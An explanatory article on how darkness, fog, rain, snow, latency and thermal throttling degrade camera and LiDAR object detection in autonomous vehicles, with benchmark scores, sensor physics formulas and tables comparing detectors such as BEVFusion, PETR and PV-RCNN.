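# Darkness, Weather and Thermal Throttling in Autonomous-Vehicle Perception

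## What a fixed perception model assumes

An autonomous vehicle repeats a short cycle in which sensors record the surroundings, perception software identifies what is there, and planning software picks a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. The perception software is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Engineers set those weights by training the network on labelled recordings of earlier drives. They then usually install it in the vehicle as a fixed model, which performs the same computation on every input, whatever the sensor quality or the computing power available.

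Conditions often change within minutes during a drive. A car may go from a sunny street into an unlit underpass, or its computer may heat up until the chip slows itself down. Whether a fixed model still works after such a change depends on what its designers assumed.

### From sensors to boxes

A camera measures the light arriving from each direction. Images capture edges, colour and lighting well, but they make it hard to locate objects in three dimensions (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). That paper, *nuScenes*, introduced a widely used public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR.

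LiDAR supplies the distance that an image lacks. The sensor emits a laser pulse and times the echo, as *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) describes for cars. Distance is the speed of light multiplied by half the flight time, so the echo from a car 70 metres away returns after roughly half a microsecond. Because each pulse gives the distance in only one direction, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) divides the instrument into a rangefinder and a scanning system that steers the beam. One full sweep yields a point cloud, the set of 3D points where the laser hit a surface. The nuScenes LiDAR turns 20 times a second and measures to within 2 centimetres. An object 3 metres away can collect 12,000 points, but one at 80 metres collects no more than about 100.

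These differences affect which objects each sensor detects well. Caesar and colleagues compared a leading camera detector with a fast LiDAR detector, measuring average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. On cars, the LiDAR detector scored 68.4 and the camera detector 47.8. On bicycles, which are thin and return few laser points, the LiDAR detector scored 1.1 and the camera detector 24.5.

Many vehicles carry both sensors for this reason, and a typical detector combines their data. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) describes a well-known example. Each sensor has its own backbone, the part of the network that turns raw data into features. A feature is a list of numbers summarising a small region. The camera backbone reduces each of the six images to a grid of 32 by 88 features. An image doesn't record distance, so the network estimates how likely each feature is to lie at each of 118 distances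 between 1 and 60 metres, and spreads the feature along its line of sight in proportion to those likelihoods. This produces about two million points per frame, which the network combines into a map of the surroundings seen from above. The LiDAR backbone sorts the point cloud into cells 7.5 centimetres wide, computes features for them and flattens these into the same kind of map.

The network then fuses the two maps by stacking them, and a few more layers correct small misalignments caused by wrong distance estimates. A detection head produces a heat map for each class of object, such as car or pedestrian, with peaks at the estimated centres of the objects. Other branches of the head estimate size, heading and velocity. The output is a list of 3D boxes, which the planning software uses.

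This network would put six black photographs through the same steps as six sharp ones. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) ran a similar test on two ordinary image detectors in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*. The run time barely changed when the images were all black, all white or random noise.

### Measures of accuracy and cost

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects. It combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough on the ground plane to the centre of a real object of the same class. The benchmark uses distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results over these limits and ten classes. Matching by centres separates finding an object from estimating its exact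 extent, which is often impossible from a sparse point cloud, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also rewards accurate boxes:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,\,e_k)\big)\Big]$$

The five errors *e* concern position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. mAP makes up half the score. Both scores run from 0 to 1 in the formula but are usually multiplied by 100. The two detectors that differed on bicycles had almost identical overall mAP, 30.4 for the camera and 30.5 for LiDAR, but their NDS was 38.4 and 45.3. The camera method misjudged velocity by an average of 1.55 metres per second, compared with 0.32 for the LiDAR method.

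A model's computation is measured in GFLOPs, the billions of arithmetic operations that one input requires. Latency is the time from receiving sensor data to producing a result, and it depends on the computer as much as on the network. The operation count predicts latency poorly. In *SWAN*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) timed a camera-only detector called PETR at 44 milliseconds for 1,100 GFLOPs on a desktop graphics card. SST, a LiDAR-only detector, needed a third of the operations but took 93 milliseconds.

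A deadline is the time by which the vehicle needs the result. One common rule sets it by the sensor's frame rate. *Chanakya* (2021) notes that a model has 33 milliseconds per frame if it is to keep pace with video at 30 frames per second. Another rule sets the deadline by how far the car travels. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of driving computers, gives the example of a car that travels at 40 kilometres per hour and corrects its course every metre. The car covers a metre in 90 milliseconds, so everything from sensing to steering must fit into that time. BEVFusion takes 119 milliseconds on a desktop card, so it would miss this deadline before planning begins.

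### Three kinds of runtime variation

Runtime variation is any change during operation that affects how well or how fast perception works. Wu and colleagues, whose network adapts to such changes, sort the common ones into three kinds.

Modality quality is how much a sensor's current data reveals about the objects to be detected. When a car turns from a lit avenue onto an unlit lane, its camera images lose most of their information, but its LiDAR works as before because it emits its own light.

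Scene complexity is how much there is to detect. A vehicle may wait at a crossing full of cyclists and pedestrians and a minute later be on an empty road. The average labelled frame in nuScenes contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians.

Available computing is how much processing the onboard chip can deliver at a given moment. On a long climb in summer, the chip may reach its temperature limit and automatically slow down, which is called thermal throttling. Other programs running on the same chip can also use some of its capacity.

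The three kinds interact, sometimes unexpectedly. Liu, Wang and Shi added simulated rain to recorded street images and timed Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes candidate objects and then examines each one. As the rain increased from none to 200 millimetres per hour, the mean run time fell from 321 to 309 milliseconds, because the rain hid objects and left the network with fewer candidates to propose and examine. YOLOv3 considers a set number of boxes in every image, and its run time showed no such dependence on how busy the scene was.

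### Two assumptions

A fixed model assumes that its inputs resemble its training data, because its weights were fitted to that data. In the nuScenes dataset, 19.4% of the labelled frames show rain and 11.6% show night. The drives took place in sun, rain and cloud at an average of 16 kilometres per hour, so the data does not prepare a network for a blizzard on a motorway.

Scores fall where examples are scarce, as they are at night, but darkness alone does not explain the night drop. In the BEVFusion paper, a camera-only detector drops from 33.7 mAP by day to 13.5 at night. A LiDAR-only detector also drops, from 62.8 to 35.4, even though LiDAR needs no daylight. The night scenes must differ in other ways, perhaps in which objects appear or in how few such scenes the training data contained.

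The other assumption is that the computer always finishes in time. Standard benchmarks compare each detection with the world as it was when the sensor fired, as if the detector had answered instantly. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) instead took the detector's most recent output, however old, at every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video and compared it with the objects' current positions in the image. Average precision fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Tracking objects, forecasting their movement and scheduling the work better raised it to 17.8. Adding simulated unlimited graphics processors raised it only to 20.3, because extra processors do not shorten the time needed to process a single frame.

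A result also keeps ageing after it arrives, because the vehicle must use it until the next one is ready. The information can therefore be up to twice as old as the latency, as Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*. With a latency of 119 milliseconds, another car moving at 40 kilometres per hour is 1.3 metres from its reported position when the box appears and 2.6 metres away just before the next box replaces it, unless later software moves the box forward.

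Some networks are designed to rely on frames being processed on time. StreamYOLO learned to predict where objects will be one frame ahead, which exactly cancels the processing delay if the computer keeps up with the camera. *DaDe* (2022) warns that the system can fail if the computer falls behind, because the network can predict only the next frame.

Engineers usually guard against lateness by setting deadlines from the slowest run they have observed. LaneNet, a lane-detection network that Liu, Wang and Shi timed, finishes within 160 milliseconds more than 95% of the time, but its slowest run puts the deadline at about 340 milliseconds. Most runs therefore leave more than half the allotted time unused, and the deadline is reliable only if the test reproduced the conditions that slow the network on the road. For their detailed profiling, the researchers held an embedded board at its highest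 clock speed and closed all other user programs. In a moving car, the processor also runs other programs and slows down when it gets too hot.

### Correct, on time, and aware of failure

Reliable perception requires correct detections, on-time delivery of those detections, and a way for the vehicle to detect when either requirement isn't met. Benchmarks mostly test correctness. Published measurements include clear cases of models that meet one of these requirements and fail another.

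PETR's run time stays at 44 milliseconds in artificial fog or darkness, but its accuracy falls to less than half. Wu and colleagues tested it on nuScenes images, where it scored 32.6 mAP on clean images, 14.7 with fog added and 14.9 with darkness added.

BEVFusion fails in the opposite way. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) devised a version of mAP that scores each detection against the object's estimated position when the computation ends. They applied it to BEVFusion, whose ordinary mAP is 68.4, on two desktop graphics cards. On each card they ran the network once in PyTorch, a common research framework, and once with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks.

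| Graphics card and software | Latency | mAP with the delay counted |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 Ti, PyTorch | 277 ms | 31.2 |
| RTX 3090, PyTorch | 119 ms | 49.2 |
| RTX 4060 Ti, TensorRT | 47 ms | 64.8 |
| RTX 3090, TensorRT | 20 ms | 68.0 |

The same network loses more than half its accuracy or almost none of it, depending on the computer and software it runs on. Accounting for delay also changes how detectors rank. On the RTX 3090 with PyTorch, a LiDAR-only detector has a lower ordinary score (64.3) than BEVFusion, but it scores higher when delay is included, 53.6 to 49.2, because it finishes in 80 milliseconds.

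Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern with camera-only detectors. BEVFormer, a slow detector, scored 31.0 mAP on an RTX 3090 and 7.4 on the much weaker GTX 1060. StreamPETR, which is about ten times faster on the stronger card, fell only from 39.1 to 36.8, although they had retrained it for each card's frame rate. A fixed model that runs faster than it needs to can lose some computing power and still produce results on time.

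mAP is a poor measure of how much a late or misplaced box affects driving. Tanaka and colleagues gave a simulated vehicle perfect detections but delayed them by half a second. The delay-aware score fell from 100 to 78.2, but the simulator's driving score fell only from 0.928 to 0.898. Placing nearby objects 0.6 metres too far away did more harm, lowering the driving score to 0.858. Placing them 0.6 metres too close raised it slightly, to 0.935, because the vehicle kept a wider margin. Ordinary mAP was about 83 for both placement errors. A "correct" detection therefore has to be correct in the respects that prevent collisions, and a single accuracy score does not capture that.

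A fixed detector is least equipped to meet the third demand. It can attach a confidence score to each box it reports, but if it misses a pedestrian in fog, there is no box to score. The planning software then receives the same output as it would for an empty road. Late results can also go unnoticed. On the embedded board that Liu, Wang and Shi tested, the operating system's deadline scheduler let a task keep running past its deadline, and nothing marked the result as late unless other software checked the time.

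A monitor outside the detector has to catch the failure. In their survey of driving computers, Liu, Lu and colleagues expect worst-case run times to exceed the deadline and recommend an interruption or an emergency stop when they do. A vehicle that stops because its monitor caught an overrun meets the third demand but not the second.

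## Cameras in darkness, fog and rain

A camera needs light from the sun, street lamps or headlights, and a clear view of the scene. Darkness reduces the light, fog obscures the scene, and water or dirt on the lens blocks part of the view. Camera-only detectors handle some of these problems far better than others, and their scores depend heavily on whether researchers tested them in real or simulated conditions.

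### Too few photons

During an exposure, each pixel collects photons, the particles of light. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Even a perfect sensor cannot avoid this photon noise, as *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) points out. The electronics that read out the pixel add an error of their own, the read noise σ. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the collected light with both errors:

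$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N+\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose σ is 5 photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, so its brightness is uncertain by 1%. A pixel that collects 100 photons at night has a ratio of about 9 and an uncertainty of 11%. If a pedestrian's coat is 5% brighter than the road behind it, the difference is clear in daylight but smaller than a single pixel's noise at night. A detector pools many pixels, so it can still find a large or nearby object when it can no longer find small and distant ones.

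Raising the gain (ISO, to photographers) amplifies the signal before the sensor converts it to a number. *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this suppresses the read noise that arises after the amplifier, which is usually the larger part. Photon noise remains, so in the night example, removing all read noise would raise the signal-to-noise ratio only from 9 to 10. The amplifier brightens this remaining noise along with the scene, and high gain also turns bright areas solid white.

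A longer exposure does collect more light, but anything that moves across the image in that time leaves a smear. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a formula for a camera that faces sideways from a moving car. The smear's length in pixels is

$$b = \frac{v\,e\,f}{z}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *e* the exposure time, *z* the distance to the object and *f* the focal length measured in pixels. Take a car at 36 kilometres per hour, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a post 10 metres away. The post smears across 1 pixel in a millisecond and 10 pixels in 10 milliseconds. Going from 100 photons back to 10,000 would take an exposure 100 times as long.

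Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this trade-off in *DarkDriving* when they photographed a closed test track by day and night. They cut the camera from 10 images a second to 6 at night to allow longer exposures, and avoided blur by keeping the car to about 14 kilometres per hour, a speed that ordinary traffic rarely allows.

### Contrast lost in fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. The standard haze model, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses to add fog to clear images, combines the two effects:

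$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records, *J* the brightness it would record in clear air, *A* the brightness of the fog itself, *d* the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. Fog multiplies the contrast between an object and its surroundings by exp(−βd). Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. When visibility is 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, so an object 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast.

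*FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, includes fog at three densities. The model gives the following remaining contrast for each:

| Visibility | Object at 25 m | Object at 50 m | Object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m (light) | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m (moderate) | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m (dense) | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

In daylight fog, a camera's pixels still receive enough photons, but most of them come from the fog. Their random arrival adds noise but no information about the scene. Software can amplify the faint contrast that remains, but it amplifies this noise too.

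The model assumes uniform fog and the same ambient light everywhere. The second assumption generally holds only by day, according to *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017). At night, lamps and headlights surround themselves with bright halos that the formula leaves out. (Fog also weakens a LiDAR pulse, on the way out and again on the way back.)

### Drops, dirt, glare and snow

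Darkness and fog degrade the whole image, although fog hides distant objects first. Rain in the air also dims distant objects, but much of its harm comes from drops on the lens, which bend and blur the light passing through them. Mud on the lens blocks the light completely. Drops and mud spoil only the patches of the image they cover and leave the rest usable.

Blur that covers only parts of an image can still reduce detection accuracy substantially. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) blurred areas of nuScenes images to match the outlines of real lens contamination from another dataset. BEVFusion, using cameras alone, fell from 35.6 to 20.9 mAP.

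Bad enough weather can block a camera's entire view. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the 58 recordings in K-Radar, a dataset that covers fog, rain, sleet and snow, by the state of the camera image. They judged 21 clean and 28 partly covered. In the other 9, the weather hid the entire image and no object was visible. K-Radar includes a lot of bad weather by design, so these counts do not measure how often weather blocks a car's cameras on the road.

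Glare also affects only parts of the image. An oncoming headlight saturates the pixels it hits, so they record white whatever else is there. A wet road adds a reflection of each lamp below it. It also reflects the car's own headlight beams forward, away from the camera, so an unlit road looks darker wet than dry. *PaniCar* (2025) tested a related case, the flashing lights of an emergency vehicle. It filmed a car with the lights on and off at ten shutter speeds, from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second, and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on the videos. The detector's confidence that a car was present fluctuated more at slower shutter speeds, so the long exposures that help in the dark made this problem worse.

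In falling snow, flakes near the lens appear as large pale blots, distant flakes merge into a haze, and wet snow sticks to the glass.

### Scores on simulated darkness and weather

Much of the evidence on camera-only 3D detection comes from synthetic corruption, meaning damage added artificially to clean recordings. The best-known benchmark is RoboBEV, first released in 2023. Its later version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), applies eight corruptions to nuScenes images, each at three severities. The darkness corruption scales brightness to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Camera-only BEVFusion scored 41.2 NDS on clean images and, averaged over the severities, 30.4 in fog, 14.6 in snow and 10.8 in darkness.

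The detector DETR3D kept 66% of its clean score in the dark, while one version of BEVDet kept 12%. Unlike DETR3D, BEVDet and BEVFusion rely on estimated distances. Xie and colleagues found that darkness and snow distort these estimates, which puts features in the wrong place.

Simulated severities are hard to translate into actual weather. RoboBEV sets fog by "thickness" and "smoothness" parameters and doesn't give the visibility in metres. Two versions of PETR kept about 80% of their NDS in that fog, whereas PETR lost more than half its mAP in the artificial fog that Wu and colleagues used. The two tests used different scores as well as different fog, and neither result shows how PETR would perform in 100-metre visibility.

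### Scores on real nights and in real weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used real images throughout. They trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large dataset of dashcam footage, and tested them on ACDC, which contains real fog, rain, snow and night. These detectors draw flat boxes on the image and do not estimate distance. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half (the shared area divided by the combined area). Average scores fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five on clear days, scored as follows:

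| Object | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 65.2 |
| Person | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 41.8 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
| Bus | 62.3 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 |
| Average | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |

Trucks and buses make up half the night average and most of its fall, but the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. The figures for cars and people, which fell by 22% and 35%, are based on far more examples. The fog result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the clear and foggy images come from different datasets. Fog does not make buses easier to see, so the foggy scenes were probably easier in some other way.

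The three YOLO models' confidence scores remained well calibrated at night, matching the share of correct boxes to within about 2 percentage points on average. But YOLO11m found only 36% of the people in the night images.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, compared day and night within a single dataset, BDD100K, so differences between datasets could not affect the result. A detector reports only boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold of an unmodified YOLOv8x on clear days, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. At night the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Lowering it enough to meet the 20% target at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planning software to use. On DAWN, a smaller set of real bad-weather photographs, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog.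 Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather met the target with no more than 6.2 false alarms per image.

*RICCARDO* (2025) reports that SparseBEV, a recent camera-only 3D detector, scored 60.1 mAP by day and 40.0 at night on real scenes from nuScenes. That test counted only the seven object classes that appear in the night scenes. An average over all ten classes can drop at night simply because three are absent, which may partly explain why BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version scored so much lower at night. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, also warns against comparing its day and night scores directly, because its night test leaves out rare classes.

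Detection also depends on the training data. Xie and colleagues trained an older detector, FCOS3D, only on day scenes, and its NDS fell from 38.7 by day to 8.5 at night. When they trained it only on dry scenes, its NDS fell much less, from 38.5 in dry weather to 32.0 in real rain.

They then added their synthetic corruptions to the training images to test them as a substitute for real night images. The night score rose from 8.5 to 12.5, closing a small part of the gap. The simulated images had brightness histograms similar to those of real ones, so matching brightness is evidently not enough. *See through the Dark* (2025) describes the "dark" corruption as lowering brightness and contrast and adding random noise. It does not add light from headlights or street lamps, which Wang and colleagues consider a general shortcoming of darkened daytime images. Some new work still relies on such images,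 including *UniDA3D* (2026), which reports its results on synthesised night, haze and rain versions of nuScenes. Scores on darkened images measure how well a detector handles dim pictures and should not be taken as measures of its performance in night driving.

### What headlights, better sensors and infrared recover

Headlights provide more light, but it spreads out as it travels. An object twice as far away receives a quarter of the light, which roughly halves its signal-to-noise ratio where photon noise dominates. Fog weakens the light further, both on its way to the object and on its way back. In 100-metre visibility, the camera receives only about 5% of the light it would receive in clear air from an object 50 metres away, and the lit droplets in front of the car add glare.

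High-dynamic-range sensors help when a scene contains both glare and deep shadow. Dynamic range is the ratio between the most light a pixel can hold and its read noise. Many of these sensors combine a short exposure, which preserves detail in bright areas such as headlights, with a long one, which captures the shadows, but moving objects shift or smear between the two. Yang and colleagues propose applying high gain only to the dark parts of a single exposure, and calculate that this would widen the range at least tenfold. The version that sets the gain for each pixel separately needs new read-out circuits, which they have not built. None of these methods removes the random variation in photon arrivals, which is about 10 photons when a shadow sends 100.

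Software can also brighten the image before detection. Wang and colleagues trained a network called SNR-Aware on matched day and night photographs of their test track. A detector tuned on the track's daytime images scored 16.6 on the night images and 55.0 after SNR-Aware brightened them. However, they had split each drive at random into training and test images, so SNR-Aware's training images included daytime views of the same stretches of road. A general-purpose detector improved only from 31.6 to 36.3, and the five other brightening methods they tried made it worse. On real nuScenes night scenes, brightening the front camera's images with SNR-Aware raised a 3D detector's average precision from 13.4 to 14.8.

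Two types of infrared camera can work in darkness. A thermal camera records the heat that people, animals and engines give off, so it needs no lamp. Its images are usually coarser than ordinary ones and do not show the colour of a traffic light, and pedestrians are hard to distinguish when the road is about as warm as their skin and clothing. A gated camera sends out a pulse of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which blocks most of the light scattered by nearer fog. Fog still weakens the pulse on its way out and back. Mud on the window of either camera blocks infrared as well as visible light.

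## LiDAR in fog, rain and snow

LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness barely affects it and even helps by removing the noise that sunlight adds to the receiver. But water or ice anywhere on the laser light's path to an object and back can absorb the light, scatter it out of the beam or send some of it straight back to the sensor.

### How far a pulse reaches

The power that returns from an object follows the LiDAR range equation:

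$$P \propto \frac{\rho\,e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^{2}}$$

*P* is the received power and *R* is the distance to the object. The reflectivity ρ is the share of the laser light that the object's surface scatters back. The attenuation coefficient α is the rate per metre at which the air removes light. It corresponds to fog density in the haze model for cameras, so visibility is again about 3/α. The object scatters light in many directions, so the share that enters the receiver shrinks with the square of the distance. The exponent contains a 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice.

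*Advances in LiDAR Hardware Technology* gives 200 metres as the typical limit of a common type of LiDAR for a surface that reflects 10% of the light. In clear air α is close to zero, so the weakest detectable return is proportional to ρ/200². With α = 0.03 per metre, or about 100 metres of visibility, the same surface reaches that limit where

$$\frac{e^{-0.06R}}{R^{2}} = \frac{1}{200^{2}}$$

which gives *R* ≈ 48 metres. A car at 80 kilometres per hour that starts braking after one second, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 57 metres to stop. The equation gives these limits for other fogs, and for a darker surface that reflects a tenth as much:

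| Visibility | Surface detectable at 200 m in clear air | Surface a tenth as reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 200 m | 63 m |
| 300 m | 85 m | 42 m |
| 100 m | 48 m | 28 m |
| 50 m | 31 m | 20 m |

The calculation assumes uniform fog, a fixed detection threshold and an object that is wider than the beam and scatters light evenly. A cable or thin pole catches less of the beam as the beam widens with distance, so its return fades faster. The calculation also ignores light scattered back by the fog, which can hide an object well inside these limits.

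### Lost points, false points and weak returns

After each pulse, the receiver records how the incoming light rises and falls. The sensor picks out the peaks and usually reports only the strongest one, two or three as points. It discards everything weaker before the object detector receives the point cloud.

Attenuation removes points from objects, starting with distant and dark ones. A detector may then miss the object or misjudge its size. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) uses a statistical model to predict which cars five LiDAR detectors would find in snow. On one of its two datasets, distance and the number of points on the car accounted for 40% to 50% of the model's predictive weight. A missing return is also ambiguous, because a beam produces no point whether it enters open sky or fades in fog.

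Backscatter adds points where nothing solid exists. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) treats fog as a "soft target" that returns a little light from every distance, most of it from close to the sensor. If the fog's return has a higher peak than the object's, the sensor reports a point in mid-air and may drop the real one. In one of the paper's foggy recordings, false points filled the open space behind a guardrail on one side of the road, while a hill on the other side returned enough light to prevent them. A detector can mistake a dense cluster of false points for an obstacle just ahead.

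*Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the strongest LiDAR return in fog still comes from the real object. The researchers parked cars 10 to 20 metres from a research LiDAR that records the full curve of returning light, and blew artificial fog in between. Where the fog cut the cars' returns to between 40% and 70% of their clear-air strength, the car's surface produced the strongest peak on 26.4% of the beams aimed at the cars. Below 40%, it did so on only 11.6%, and it was among the three strongest peaks on 34.9%. The fog machine made small, dense clouds, so these percentages may not hold in natural fog.

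Fog also weakens the returns that reach the sensor. Many detectors use a point's intensity, the strength of its return, along with its position. When visibility is 100 metres, a return from 50 metres away has only 5% of its clear-air intensity, so a white car can look like a black one. The Velodyne sensor that Hahner and colleagues studied rescales its intensities to fill the full intensity scale in every sweep, which makes the loss hard to correct.

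Fog droplets measure 1 to 20 micrometres, according to *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*. Raindrops and snowflakes are far larger and fewer, so they tend to produce scattered single points in a LiDAR scan. In WADS-3D, Yang and Bos's dataset of winter drives in northern Michigan, snowflakes account for 9% of the points on average and 28% in the worst sweep.

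### Wet roads, dirty windows and the choice of laser

A wet road reflects the laser beam forward, as it does headlights, so patches of road are missing from the point cloud. Dark paint absorbs most of the pulse in any weather.

Ice, mud or insects on the sensor's window block the same directions in every sweep until someone cleans the window. The light passes through the window twice, so a film of dirt that lets half the light through each time leaves a quarter of the return. This cuts the clear-air range from 200 to 100 metres.

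Most automotive LiDARs use a wavelength of 905 nanometres, and most of the others use 1,550. Safety rules allow a stronger laser at 1,550 nanometres because the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina, but the detectors cost more. Water absorbs 1,550-nanometre light over 100 times more strongly than 905-nanometre light. Based on the absorption coefficients in *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors*, a pulse that passes through a 1-millimetre film of water and back keeps 98% of its power at 905 nanometres and 12% at 1,550.

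Reviews disagree about whether 905-nanometre or 1,550-nanometre LiDAR works better in fog. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) cites comparisons in which the 905-nanometre sensors had 60% more range in fog and twice the range in heavy rain. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) reports that 1,550-nanometre models appear to do better in heavy fog because they emit more power, and *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2026 review, also calls that wavelength less sensitive to fog. The answer probably depends on whether the two lasers are compared at equal power or at the power the rules allow for each.

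However, extra power adds little range in thick fog. By the range equation, a laser ten times as powerful extends the range from 200 metres to 632 in clear air, but only from 48 metres to 72 in the fog. It also increases the backscatter from the fog tenfold.

LiDAR sensors operating at 905 and 1,550 nanometres fail differently in snow and rain. *Red versus Infrared* (2025) ran both at once in arctic conditions and found that the 1,550-nanometre sensor picked up more snow and so produced more clutter. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes a drive through heavy rain in which the 905-nanometre sensor produced scattered false points from drops and splashes, while the 1,550-nanometre sensor lost point density and intensity and produced clusters of false points close to the car.

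### Scores in simulated and real weather

Hahner and colleagues reported early LiDAR-only results in real fog. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear-weather scenes from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, then tested them on clear, lightly foggy and densely foggy scenes. PV-RCNN, the best of the five in dense fog, had an average precision on cars of 77.1 in clear weather, 70.2 in light fog and 46.0 in dense fog.

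They then used the range equation and their backscatter model to simulate fog in the clear training scenes, and retrained the detectors with it. PV-RCNN's dense-fog score rose to 47.4, recovering 1.4 of the 31 points it had lost. PointPillars, the weakest of the five detectors, improved more, from 35.2 to 39.1. Training can teach a detector to ignore false LiDAR points and to work with fewer real ones, but it can't restore the missing LiDAR points.

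Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, extended simulation to snow, wet roads and other faults. They tested existing detectors, without retraining them for the damage, on altered recordings from KITTI, an older German driving dataset. For dark vehicles they deleted random points from vehicles, and for a dirty window they deleted whole beams. The scores below are mAP, averaged over three severities:

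| Simulated condition | PV-RCNN | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Fog | 55.4 | 53.2 | 45.7 |
| Snow | 52.1 | 54.9 | 35.8 |
| Wet road | 72.9 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Dark vehicles | 63.0 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| Blocked beams | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |

The wet road did no harm because the simulation removed points only from the ground. Real rain also wets the cars and fills the air with drops and spray. The fog levels do not correspond to particular visibilities, because Kong and colleagues set severity by the strength of the backscatter and drew the attenuation at random. Their mildest backscatter setting is almost nine times the value that Hahner and colleagues used for 50-metre visibility, so the benchmark mostly tests resistance to false points.

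Yang and Bos tested five detectors trained on clear KITTI scenes in real snow, using the WADS-3D dataset. Average precision on cars rose as snowfall grew heavier, which the simulation does not predict. The same trend appeared, though less steadily, on CADC, a Canadian winter dataset, after they fine-tuned the detectors for its coarser LiDAR.

When Yang and Bos filtered the falling snow out of WADS-3D, scores improved at every snowfall level. Scores still rose with heavier snowfall, because the cars in the snowier sweeps had more LiDAR points on them. They suggest that settled snow enlarges a car and turns its glossy paint into a matt surface, which returns light even from steep angles. Their separate controlled study with four LiDARs found both effects on snow-covered vehicles. Robo3D simulates snow in the air but not on the cars. The benefit of settled snow may not extend to pedestrians,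 whom neither test included.

Scores from K-Radar, the bad-weather dataset, look more alarming. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *RADE-Net*, list average precision on cars for Voxel-RCNN, a LiDAR-only detector, and for their own detector, which uses only radar:

| Weather | LiDAR only (Voxel-RCNN) | Radar only (RADE-Net) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.8 | 60.7 |
| Overcast | 69.6 | 72.0 |
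| Fog | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Rain | 47.1 | 55.4 |
| Sleet | 46.9 | 63.6 |
| Light snow | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Heavy snow | 37.2 | 67.6 |

The LiDAR score is 12 points lower under an overcast sky, although clouds do not interfere with a laser. The radar score is also 25 points higher in fog, which does not improve radar. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the radar pattern to differences in the number and distance of the labelled objects in each kind of weather. The drop from 81.8 to 37.2 in heavy snow therefore reflects both the snow and the different scenes. Comparing the two detectors within one row is safer because both were tested in the same weather.

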